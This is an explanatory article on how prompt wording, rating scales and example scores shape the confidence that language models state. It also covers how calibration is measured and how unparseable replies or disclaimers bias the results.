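# How prompt wording and examples affect the confidence that language models report

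## What is a confidence prompt, and how is its output judged?

A confidence prompt asks a language model to report how likely its answer is to be correct. The model writes this report the same way it writes the answer, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, it might write "Canberra" followed by "85%". That number, or a phrase such as "very likely" in its place, is the model's verbalized confidence. It depends on how well the model can handle the question, but also on the scale offered, the wording of the request, any sample answers in the prompt, and when the request comes.

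People usually ask a model for its confidence to decide what to do with one particular answer, and a test score does not help much with that. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, one of which reports low confidence on its mistakes while the other reports the same confidence throughout. Only the first model's confidence helps users find the mistakes and check them. The system can send a low-confidence answer to a human expert, the use that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had in mind in *Just Ask for Calibration*, or withhold it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that withholding is often preferable, since some users disregard a low-confidence warning. Software agents, which act without a person reading each step, can use the reported confidence to decide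 whether to act, ask or stop.

A model's confidence can also be estimated from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer, but many developers of closed models do not release those, and people who use a chat product see only text. Developers also rarely publish figures on how well confidence matches correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such figures. So anyone who wants to know how far to trust a current model's stated confidence generally has to write a confidence prompt and test it.

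### The parts of the prompt

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) includes the full text of the 17 confidence prompts it tested. The most elaborate one, called "combo", has every part that a confidence prompt normally has. The table compares its parts with the versions in other prompts from the set.

| Part | In the "combo" prompt | Elsewhere in the set |
|---|---|---|
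| Task instruction | Give your "best guess" | Give your "answer"; give four guesses, ranked; reason step by step first |
| Definition of the scale | The probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is "correct or plausible" | A "confidence score" in percent; a letter from A to E; one of five phrases from "very low" to "very high" |
| Advice | Consider the difficulty of the task, gaps in knowledge and other sources of uncertainty | None |
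| Format rule | Two labelled lines and no other words; "NO ANSWER" if the model has none | Different labels, looser rules |
| Examples | Five sample questions with answers and scores | One, or none |
| Question | The question, with its options if it has any | The same |

Each of these wording choices affects what the reported number means. Asking for a "confidence score" leaves the meaning of a 70 undefined, while asking for "the probability that your answer is correct" makes it a 70% chance of being correct. "Correct or plausible" is less precise, because a wrong answer can be plausible and so deserve a high number.

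The format rule helps a program find the score in the reply. The parse rate is the share of replies from which the program can extract a valid value. Yang and colleagues left out the Falcon and Mistral model families because they had trouble getting the right format from them, and they wrote extra rules to handle replies from the other models that didn't follow the format. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had less trouble with five small open models, but in their worst case about one reply in ten was unusable.

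A few-shot prompt is one that contains worked examples. An example score is a confidence value shown in a prompt, even if it only illustrates the format and has no real question attached. The five example scores in "combo" are 0.47, 0.89, 0.77, 0.24 and 0.08. Yang and colleagues chose these values, rather than measuring them, to cover the range without favouring any region of the scale. As a result, the examples are a poor guide to judging answers. A correct answer about the digit 5 in 145,826 has a score of 0.77, while "Environment of Italy", given as the country that produces the most silk in Europe, has 0.89.

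### Calibration and ranking

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of all the answers with a score of 80%, 80% should be correct, and likewise for every other value:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = c) = c$$

This can only be judged over many answers, because one right or wrong answer doesn't show whether 80% was the right confidence to report.

The common measure of how far scores depart from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into groups of similar score (bins). In each group, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers. Then average the gaps, giving large groups more weight:

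$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ the number of answers overall, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share correct and $\mathrm{conf}$ the average score. Suppose a model gives ten answers a score of 90% and six of them are correct. The gap is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30, and if those ten are the whole test, the ECE is 0.30. If the model gives ten more answers a score of 60% and six of those are correct, their gap is zero and the ECE over all twenty falls to 0.15. The number of groups is a convention that varies between papers (Yang and colleagues use 20, Kim and Kang use 10), so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

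The other standard measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ordering gives 1.0, and an uninformative one gives 0.5. The ten answers at 90% all tie, so their AUROC is 0.5.

If the model instead gives its six correct answers 95% and its four wrong ones 85%, the AUROC rises to 1.0, because any cut-off between the two values separates all the correct answers from the wrong ones. But the ECE worsens to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Conversely, giving all ten answers 60% would result in an ECE of zero but wouldn't separate correct answers from wrong ones at all.

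Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of the answers scored "90%" are correct. They rank well if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, whatever the numbers are. A company that sends the least confident fifth of its answers to a human checker needs good ranking and can tolerate inflated numbers, but a nurse who reads "90%" beside a drug dose needs calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures ranking, less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems right for the nurse but doubtful for the company.

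Some tests instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of fifteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% correct, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 with only 70.5% correct, so even among recent models, greater accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee better confidence estimates. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing with a one-in-four chance of being right and stating 25% confidence every time.

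The choice of questions also affects these measures. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a very hard benchmark that asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. It reported calibration errors above 70% for all the leading models of the time, using a measure related to ECE that squares the gaps before averaging. The models were clearly overconfident, but the organizers had also rejected any question that leading models could already answer, so even moderate confidence scores badly on this benchmark.

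### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Token confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, read from its output distribution. Since a long answer multiplies many probabilities together and ends up with a tiny product, researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean:

$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T\right)^{1/T}$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The main advantage of this score is that it can be calculated without asking the model how confident it is.

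Token probabilities may not measure a model's confidence in a claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that these probabilities apply to particular wordings of a claim, not to the claim itself. If a model could equally well write "titanium", "Titanium (Ti)" or "it's titanium", the probability is split among them, even if the model is sure of the answer. A stated number avoids this problem because it can refer to the claim in any wording.

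Token confidence also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Their main models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, all tested on four sets of questions. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when the same answers followed the confidence prompt that had originally produced them.

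Token confidence also ranked the answers differently after the two prompts, and this reversed which kind of confidence did better. Verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token confidence had 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the confidence prompt. A claim that one kind ranks answers better is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the researchers read the token probabilities.

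The type of model also matters. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may well follow a request for a probability with another request. It generally needs worked examples that show what should come next. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products, is further trained to follow requests.

Instruction tuning tends to harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question into the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, raised ECE by a further 2.7 points. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some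 with under a billion parameters. On mathematics, though, they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering. The paper measured the probabilities of the models' answers, so its results don't show that a base model can state a sensible confidence level in words.

### From training to prompting

Lin and colleagues were the first to show that a model could learn to do this. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model, and a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem. They measured how often GPT-3 correctly answered each subtype of addition and subtraction problem, then trained it on about 10,000 examples to state that rate as its confidence.

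The trained model's skill at stating its confidence carried over only partly to new kinds of problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated numbers had a squared error of 22.0 (a Brier score times 100, where lower is better), compared with 37.4 for token confidence. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers did worse than token confidence, 15.5 to 10.4, and giving the same number every time would have done as well. When the model had to express confidence in words, arbitrary names like "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as labels than "low" and "high". Without this training, GPT-3 came close to the trained version when its prompt included 50 worked examples.

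In 2023, researchers began asking models that already followed instructions to state their confidence. Tian and colleagues got well-calibrated numbers this way, while Xiong and colleagues, in the same year, mostly got overconfident ones. Yang and colleagues later ran prompts from both studies on the same models and found that calibration differed between the prompts, especially in the larger models, so the prompts explain at least part of the disagreement.

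Two confidence prompts that mean the same to a person can produce different scores for the same answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in models ranging from OLMo 2 7B to GPT-4o. They worded one confidence request in seven ways, using different numerical scales, replacing "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and replacing numbers with lists of phrases. After they converted all the replies to a scale from 0 to 1, the scores for a given answer had a standard deviation of about 0.09 on average. The standard deviation was about 0.01 when they reworded only the earlier request for the answer.

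The second figure is an average, so it can hide large differences in individual cases. In one case, Xia and colleagues asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which element has the symbol Ti, using ten variants of the instruction to answer briefly. The model gave an equivalent answer every time, but its stated confidence was 1.00 after five of the variants and 0.00 after the other five, even though the wording of the confidence request stayed the same.

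## Why do models give disclaimers or unusable replies instead of a number?

A model's reply to a confidence prompt may contain no score, so it can't be used to measure calibration. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) reports some early examples. The study tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and two small open models, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Zephyr-7B. Its confidence prompt showed a question, the answer options and the model's answer, then offered six lettered phrases, from "a. Very Certain" to "f. Very Uncertain". Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B sometimes chose several phrases, or none.

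The table lists their examples alongside replies from two studies of newer models. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) tested reasoning models on competition problems. Three of the examples are invented to illustrate kinds of failure for which these papers quote no replies.

| Kind of reply | Sample | Origin |
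|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "As an AI, I don't have confidence in my answers." | Invented |
| Answer or explanation instead of a rating | "DNA sequence. because most carcinogens cause cancer by altering the DNA" | Phi-2, Kumar and colleagues |
| Several options at once | "g. Fairly certain, h. Moderately certain, i. Somewhat certain, j. Not certain" | Phi-2, Kumar and colleagues |
| Options repeated back | "Other options were: A. eardrum C. death, D. Injury" | Zephyr-7B, Kumar and colleagues |
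| Words where the prompt wanted a number | "somewhat confident" | *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* |
| Number after stray text | "score) 70" | *Prefix Consistency* |
| Range | "70–80%" | Invented |
| Wrong scale | "85", on a scale from 0 to 1 | Invented |

A reply on the wrong scale can cause errors that no one notices. An "85" on a scale from 0 to 1 is plainly out of range, and dividing by 100 fixes it. But on a scale from 0 to 100, a "1" could mean 1% or complete certainty. A program will record it as 1% and count it as a success, so a high parse rate doesn't prove that the program read the scores correctly.

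### Disclaimers and refusals

A disclaimer about self-assessment is different from a refusal to answer the question, although scoring rules often treat them the same. *Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnknownBench, a test set that includes the question "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" Eprurg doesn't exist, so the right reply is to say so and decline to name a capital. A model that does this could also be very confident that its reply is right. If it then writes that an AI has no confidence to report, it has handled the question properly and failed only to give a rating.

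Liu and colleagues used separate prompts for the response and for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was the best at refusing among the models of the time, declining 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones.

Models sometimes refuse for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, so a refusal doesn't always indicate low confidence. Most refusals in *ConfidenceBench* came from questions that asked for things like the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, mainly because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

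A prompt can let a model decline to answer and still collect a guess and a confidence score. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) instructs a model that doesn't know the answer to write "I don't know", leave the confidence field blank, and enter its best guess and its confidence in that guess in two other fields. The "NO ANSWER" option in Yang and colleagues' "combo" prompt is cruder because it yields neither a guess nor a score.

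### Likely causes

Most explanations of these failures are conjecture. Assistant training may cause the disclaimers. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) describes a format for training replies in which the model apologizes for being unable to answer "with any degree of confidence". A model trained on many such apologies might produce one when the user only wants a number, though it is a guess that this happened in commercial models. But assistant training also seems to help models give ratings. Liu and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 2 couldn't use the 0-to-10 scale properly, while the chat versions could, though not very accurately.

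Kumar and colleagues suggested that Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B struggled because small models have trouble producing answers and evaluating them at the same time. They didn't test this, and their examples also fit simpler explanations. The rating scale stopped at "f", so when Phi-2 added options "g" to "j", it seems to have been continuing the list instead of following the request. The prompt also contained two lettered lists, one of answers and one of ratings. F was "erosion" in the first and "very uncertain" in the second, so Zephyr-7B may have confused the two when it explained why F was correct.

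An ambiguous request can do even more damage. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven small instruction-tuned models. Five of them got 59% to 76% of the questions right when the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) asked for an answer and a percentage. The same five scored 4.2% or less when the system prompt told them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" into one of ten classes, with no reasoning or explanation. At least 96% of their replies to this second prompt could still be parsed.

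The wording probably caused this, because the prompt referred to "the answer above" when there was no answer above. The models apparently gave a confidence class without answering the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses the same ten classes and nearly the same words, but its prompt first shows the question and the model's earlier answer.

### How often replies fail

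The share of replies without a readable score ranges from almost zero to more than half across recent models. *Prefix Consistency* asked five open reasoning models to score their answers from 0 to 100. Nemotron2-9B and Ministral3-14B gave a readable score more than 99% of the time, but GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-30B failed to give one in 19% to 56% of replies, depending on the problem set.

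The program that read the replies caused many of these failures. It looked for a number before the first closing bracket, so it found none in "score) 70" or "(C) 80%". Nemotron2-9B typically wrote a number and a bracket and then stopped, using about five tokens. The models with high failure rates wrote 30 to 200 tokens even when they succeeded, so they had more chances to write a stray bracket.

How often models give a usable reply also depends on the task. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families in English and 16 African languages. On exam questions, 92.7% of replies in English and 91.1% in the African languages could be parsed. When the models only had to judge how two sentences were related, the rates were 99.9% and 97.8%. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) could use only 574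 of 1,368 replies from two Llama models on trick questions. The paper lists refusals, truncated replies and phrases such as "moderately confident" among the causes, but doesn't say how common each was.

Among commercial models, *ConfidenceBench* found a refusal rate of 18.7% for GPT-5 Nano and close to zero for the Claude and Gemini 3 models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a usable reply all 600 times. But in *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgments, 22.3% of Opus 4.6's replies contained no readable yes or no. *AMEL* didn't ask for confidence scores, but its result shows that a model can reliably give usable replies to one prompt and not to another.

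These counts don't separate disclaimers from other failures, so they can't show how often a current model declines to rate itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a slightly closer measure, counting 54 replies that hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The researchers had no rule for scoring these and left them out.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, show in the most detail how the parse rate depends on the prompt. They studied models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, focusing on five instruction-tuned ones, on five sets of questions. They worded each task in five ways and ran 500 questions per combination. They then used the same follow-up message each time to ask for confidence as a decimal from 0.0 to 1.0, and only the number. They averaged calibration results only over combinations with a parse rate of at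 least 0.80.

Mistral-7B had a high parse rate on most combinations but a very low one with one wording of the task. With that wording, only one reply in 500 could be parsed (a rate of 0.002) on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The table shows the model's parse rates for four of the wordings and for a rerun of the first that asked for a percentage.

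| Questions | Surface paraphrase | Instruction moved | Three worked examples | No explicit instruction | Surface paraphrase, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.988 | 0.324 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.046 | 0.346 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.134 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.100 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.776 |
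| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.424 | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0.952 | 0.642 |

The confidence request is identical across the first four columns, so the differences must come from the text before it. For the science and exam questions, the surface paraphrase told the model to answer with only the letter of the correct option. Mistral-7B may have kept following that instruction when the follow-up asked for a number. This can't be the whole explanation, because the worked examples produced even fewer usable replies on MMLU-Pro. The setup was also strict, because it cut replies off after eight tokens and its parser rejected any with more than one value.

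### What the missing replies do to the results

Researchers usually drop the replies they can't parse. This is harmless if the failures are random, but they often aren't. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 800 parse, with a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75. The other 200 are disclaimers, and only 30% of the answers that came with them are correct. Overall accuracy is then

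$$\frac{800\times 0.75+200\times 0.30}{1000}=0.66$$

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy now depends on what the researcher does with the disclaimers.

| Treatment of the 200 disclaimers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Score them 0.85, like the rest | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Score them 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Score them 0 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

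The smallest gap is the most misleading because it is small only when two errors cancel. The parsed scores are 0.10 too high, and the zeros are 0.30 too low. If each set falls into its own group, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14.

Papers have handled refusals and unusable replies in different ways. *ConfidenceBench* gives a refusal 25% confidence and a random answer, because dropping refusals would favor models that refuse hard questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) gives unreadable scores a zero. Grimbly counted failed replies as wrong and gave them the model's mean confidence, which raised ECE by 0.051 in English and 0.029 in the African languages.

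The example assumes that models disclaim when they are likely to be wrong. Hiremath and Hiremath raise this as a risk but don't show that it happens. Among the models that Cacioli tested, replies failed to parse more often when the answer was correct (18.8%) than when it was wrong (10.1%). If replies that failed to parse were excluded at those rates, a model that is right 60% of the time would appear to be right 57.5% of the time, which would make it look more overconfident than it is.

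Comparisons between prompts or conditions can also be biased, since each may lose different replies. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed models' internal computations and then asked the models to report on them. Unreadable replies became more common as the disturbance grew, so the remaining replies were a selected sample. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models monitor themselves, reported that one treatment reduced its main failure measure by 72.9%, but by only 55.5% when missing replies counted as incorrect.

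Missing replies sometimes have little effect on how well confidence scores appear to work. *Prefix Consistency* replaced each missing score with the median for the same problem, and AUROC changed by at most 0.031, even where half the scores were missing. This is only limited reassurance, because the 0-to-100 scores barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC between 0.44 and 0.61.

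It is safer to publish the parse rate for every prompt and calculate the results with the missing confidence values set to their extremes. In the example, giving the disclaimers a confidence of 0 or 1 produces a gap of anywhere from 0.02 to 0.22. *AMEL* did the equivalent for its unreadable yes-or-no judgments. The direction of its main effect held, but the size remained uncertain.

A cut-off such as Karmakar and Chatterjee's 0.80 excludes the worst wordings. Moving it to 0.70 or 0.90 changed their overconfidence estimates on MMLU-Pro by at most 0.020. But a cut-off can also leave very few wordings to average. For Llama-3.2-3B, three wordings passed when the follow-up asked for a decimal, with an average overconfidence of 0.600. Only one passed when it asked for a percentage, with an overconfidence of 0.316, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the scale.

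### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a strict format rule, but it often isn't enough. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* told its models to respond with the number only and still got no usable number from 4% to 11% of replies. *ConfidenceBench* had more success by asking for a JSON object (a standard layout of labelled fields) and showing a sample. But the sample contained a probability of 75, and an example score can shift the model's scores towards it.

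Another option is to allow any text in the reply but require the score on a fixed final line. A program that reads only that line will ignore any disclaimer or reasoning before it. This takes more tokens, and a long reply may hit the length limit before the line appears. *Semantic-level Reward* lists such truncation as a cause of missing scores even in models trained to give confidence in a fixed format, although at least 94% of their replies had a readable score.

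A second call, made after the model has answered, avoids the confusion in Cacioli's prompt, but it can use more tokens than expected because a reasoning model may think at length about the rating. In *Prefix Consistency*, Ministral3-14B used around 1,700 to 2,200 tokens per confidence request, roughly a quarter of what it used on the problem. The call has to include the original answer, because otherwise the score may belong to a different answer from the one the user sees. Grimbly used separate prompts for token confidence and verbalized confidence, each of which produced its own answer, and the two answers agreed only 73% of the time on the African-language exam questions.

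Making the parser accept more reply formats uses no extra tokens, but it can replace missing scores with wrong ones. One reply in *Prefix Consistency* was "analysis) 87 (commentary?) (final) 93". Only the word "final" suggests that 93 is the right score, and a program that takes the first number would record 87.

The program that reads the answers can fail in the same way and distort calibration just as badly. Karmakar and Chatterjee used a program that looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply. On ARC-Challenge, average accuracy ranged from 0.705 to 0.897 across the five main models when they answered directly. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, replies began with words such as "The" or "Let", the program missed the letter further down, and apparent accuracy fell by 72% to 88%. All five models seemed to do worse than random guessing. Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 0.897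 to 0.104, so a stated confidence of 0.90 would have looked extremely overconfident.

Two fixes recovered most or all of the lost accuracy without redoing the reasoning. Searching for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered 93.8% on average. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of the reasoning and allowing the model to write only A, B, C or D recovered 102.7%, slightly more than was lost. The search did worst on Qwen-2.5-7B, recovering 76.4%, because that model sometimes repeated a letter over and over and the search picked up an early one.

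Retrying a failed request is simple, but it doesn't help if the model always picks its most probable token, as in Cacioli's experiment, because the same prompt then produces the same reply. The retry needs some randomness or a different prompt. A model that gives a disclaimer nine times out of ten will produce a number after enough retries, and researchers should record that it took several attempts.

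Allowing only certain letters, as in the second repair, is a form of constrained decoding. At each step the program blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$p'(t)=\frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u\in A}p(u)}\quad\text{for } t\in A$$

Here $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, $p(t)$ the model's original probability for token $t$, and $p'(t)$ the new one. Some providers offer this as "structured output", where the developer specifies the fields and the provider enforces them. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, suggests it as the remedy for unreadable replies, which made up 0.69% of replies from Claude Opus 5 and 3.06% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Structured output also hides disclaimers, but adding a permitted value for "no score" keeps them countable.

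### Is a forced number meaningless?

Suppose a model's reply has a 0.97 probability of starting with "I", as in "I can't rate my confidence", a 0.02 probability of starting with "90" and a 0.01 probability of starting with "50". If the program allows only numbers, the probability of "90" rises to 0.67 and that of "50" to 0.33. The recorded score will usually be 90, which suggests high confidence, although the model would almost always have declined to give a score.

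The forced number could still be informative if the model tends to give "90" on questions it gets right and "50" on the others, but a readable score may also carry no information. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. Its average stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8 out of 100 with constrained decoding and about 99 without, so the constraint did not cause the high confidence. The scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.471), and 67.9% of the answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80.

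The seven models Cacioli tested gave similar numbers without any constraint. On average, 91.7% of their readable percentages were 95 or higher, and two of the models never went below 50. The scores ranked answers slightly better than chance, with AUROC between 0.527 and 0.683, but almost all of that advantage came from the few replies below the ceiling.

A direct test would be to collect the questions on which a model disclaims, ask them again with constrained decoding that forces a number, and calculate AUROC for only those replies. If it is near 0.5, the forced scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the disclaimer was the more useful reply.

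## What do example answers in the prompt do to the reported scores?

A worked example shows a model what a valid reply looks like, but it has to include a score, and that score may affect the ones the model reports. Without examples, a model can give unusable replies, as Phi-2 did when Kumar and colleagues tested it, and the risk is greatest with base models.

### Scored examples in UnknownBench

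In 2023, Liu and colleagues wanted one confidence prompt that would work on every model they tested with UnknownBench, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. They tried at least two prompts with scored examples, one using a scale from 1 to 5 and the other a scale from 0 to 100. In both, they gave the same three examples and asked the model to rate how well it could handle a question instead of answering it.

| Example question | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
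|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 5 | 98 |
| Reasons why eating watermelon causes cancer | 3 | 33 |
| The meaning of "pruzwth", an invented word | 1 | 7 |

The examples rank in the same order on both scales, but the watermelon question is at the midpoint of the first and well below the midpoint of the second. A model that followed these examples might report moderate confidence on a question with a false premise under the first prompt and low confidence under the second.

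The 1-to-5 prompt had two further flaws. Liu and colleagues told the model to put its number in square brackets and gave "[2]" to illustrate, which added a fourth example score without a question. They also labelled the example scores "confidence" but the blank for the model's own score "uncertainty". A model that followed the second label literally would give a 5 when its confidence was lowest.

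Liu and colleagues found that examples affected "the scoring pattern", but they gave no figures, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. They chose a scale from 0 to 10 without scored examples, which they said worked well across different models. They made this judgment while developing a prompt, and it is weaker evidence than a measured comparison.

Their final prompt still included an example, but with placeholders. Its question was "a question" and its confidence was "[a number between 0 to 10]", which showed where the score goes without suggesting a value. They also noted that Llama 2 models might need the prompt to end with an opening bracket, so that a number would naturally come next. Even so, they thought the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were perhaps too small to follow the request effectively.

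Removing the scored examples didn't spread the scores out. On the 2,266 answerable questions in one part of UnknownBench, the published counts imply that Claude 2 gave a rating of 7 or 8 about 90% of the time. This concentration of nearly all scores on one or two values is called score collapse, and example scores can't have caused it here because the prompt contained none. The ratings were also too high, since only 42% of the answers to questions rated 8 were correct. They were still somewhat useful for ranking, as accuracy rose from 13% at a rating of 3 to 52% at 9.

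### A search over example scores

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the example scores. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks, eight in which the model chose from a list of options and two in which it wrote its own answer. The models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply.

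The main question was how closely a model's stated confidence follows its internal signals. For the eight tasks with options, the internal signal was token confidence, the probability of the chosen option relative to the other options. The average correlation between stated and token confidence on individual questions was only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

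Zhang and colleagues searched over example scores with three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three of the eight tasks: Conceptual Combinations and Ruin Names, which are about words, and Temporal Sequences, which is about the timing of events. Each prompt included two worked examples, and the researchers varied the pair of scores attached to them. One version of the prompt explained the confidence scale once at the top, and the other repeated the request and the scale after every question.

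In the Ruin Names task, the model must choose which of four altered titles is a joke. The first prompt included two example answers, "the gins of navarone" with a confidence of 5 and "toe avengers" with a confidence of 6. The model then had to find the joke version of "the rolling stones". Both example answers are correct, and the prompt defined 10 as complete trust in the answer, so the examples are underconfident if their scores are read as judgments.

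In this search, the prompts for instruction-tuned models contained no worked examples. The researchers varied the single example score in the format instructions, using each value from 1 to 10, a random value, or no score.

When the two example scores were identical, the base models reported a narrower range of scores, which lowered the correlation with token confidence. A very high example score pushed the reported scores up, often to between 8 and 10. Accuracy and correlation tended to be better when the two example scores were close but unequal. Zhang and colleagues chose (5, 6) for the first base prompt, (4, 5) for the second, and a single example score of 2 for the instruction-tuned models.

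They attribute these results to the spread of the reported scores. If a model gives every answer a 7, its scores can't separate high-confidence answers from the others. This accounts for the trouble with identical scores and very high ones, but it doesn't explain why close pairs beat distant ones. If spread were all that mattered, a pair such as (2, 9) should do better than (5, 6).

One possible reason is that the example questions were too similar in difficulty to justify very different scores. Pairing one easy joke with a confidence score of 2 and another with a 9 would suggest that confidence has little to do with the question, while a 5 and a 6 would be less misleading. Testing this conjecture would require pairing very different scores with questions that differ in difficulty.

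The example scores influenced the reported scores but did not determine them. In the main experiment, smaller base models often gave 8 or 10, even though none of the chosen example scores was above 6. In a later test, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reported an average score of 8.43 before the researchers added remarks to change the tone of the prompt.

The spread of reported scores also differed between models that saw the same examples. The standard deviation was 1.23 points for the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, but only 0.71 for its Qwen3 counterpart. A pair of example scores that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for its successor.

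### Were these the best example scores?

The search supports (5, 6), (4, 5) and 2 as choices for Zhang and colleagues' own purpose, which was to study how stated confidence relates to token confidence. It doesn't show that these scores give the best calibration, because calibration was not one of the criteria. The researchers balanced accuracy against correlation, and correlation ignores any constant shift or stretch of the scores:

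$$\operatorname{corr}(a+bX,\;Y)=\operatorname{corr}(X,\;Y)\quad\text{for } b>0$$

Here $X$ is the stated confidence, $Y$ is the token confidence, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. Suppose a model's token confidence in four answers is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and its stated confidence is 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. The correlation is 1.0, although each stated confidence is 0.3 below the token confidence.

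Token confidence was also a poor guide to correctness in some of these models. When the prompt asked for confidence, the expected calibration error of token confidence was 0.286 for the instruction-tuned models, compared with 0.140 and 0.129 for the base models under the two prompts. If example scores make an instruction-tuned model's stated confidence follow its token confidence, the stated confidence could therefore have the same errors.

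The Ruin Names task makes this problem worse. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an outlier because models did fairly badly on it even though their stated and token confidence agreed well. They suggest that both kinds of confidence may reflect how familiar a title looks, even when the model picks the wrong option. Ruin Names was one of only three tasks used in the search, so the search may have favored example scores that strengthen the link between confidence and familiarity.

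The main evaluation reuses the three tasks and three models from the search. The other five tasks with options are a fairer test of the chosen scores, but the main evaluation didn't compare those scores with alternatives, so it can't show whether (5, 6) would also have done best on new tasks.

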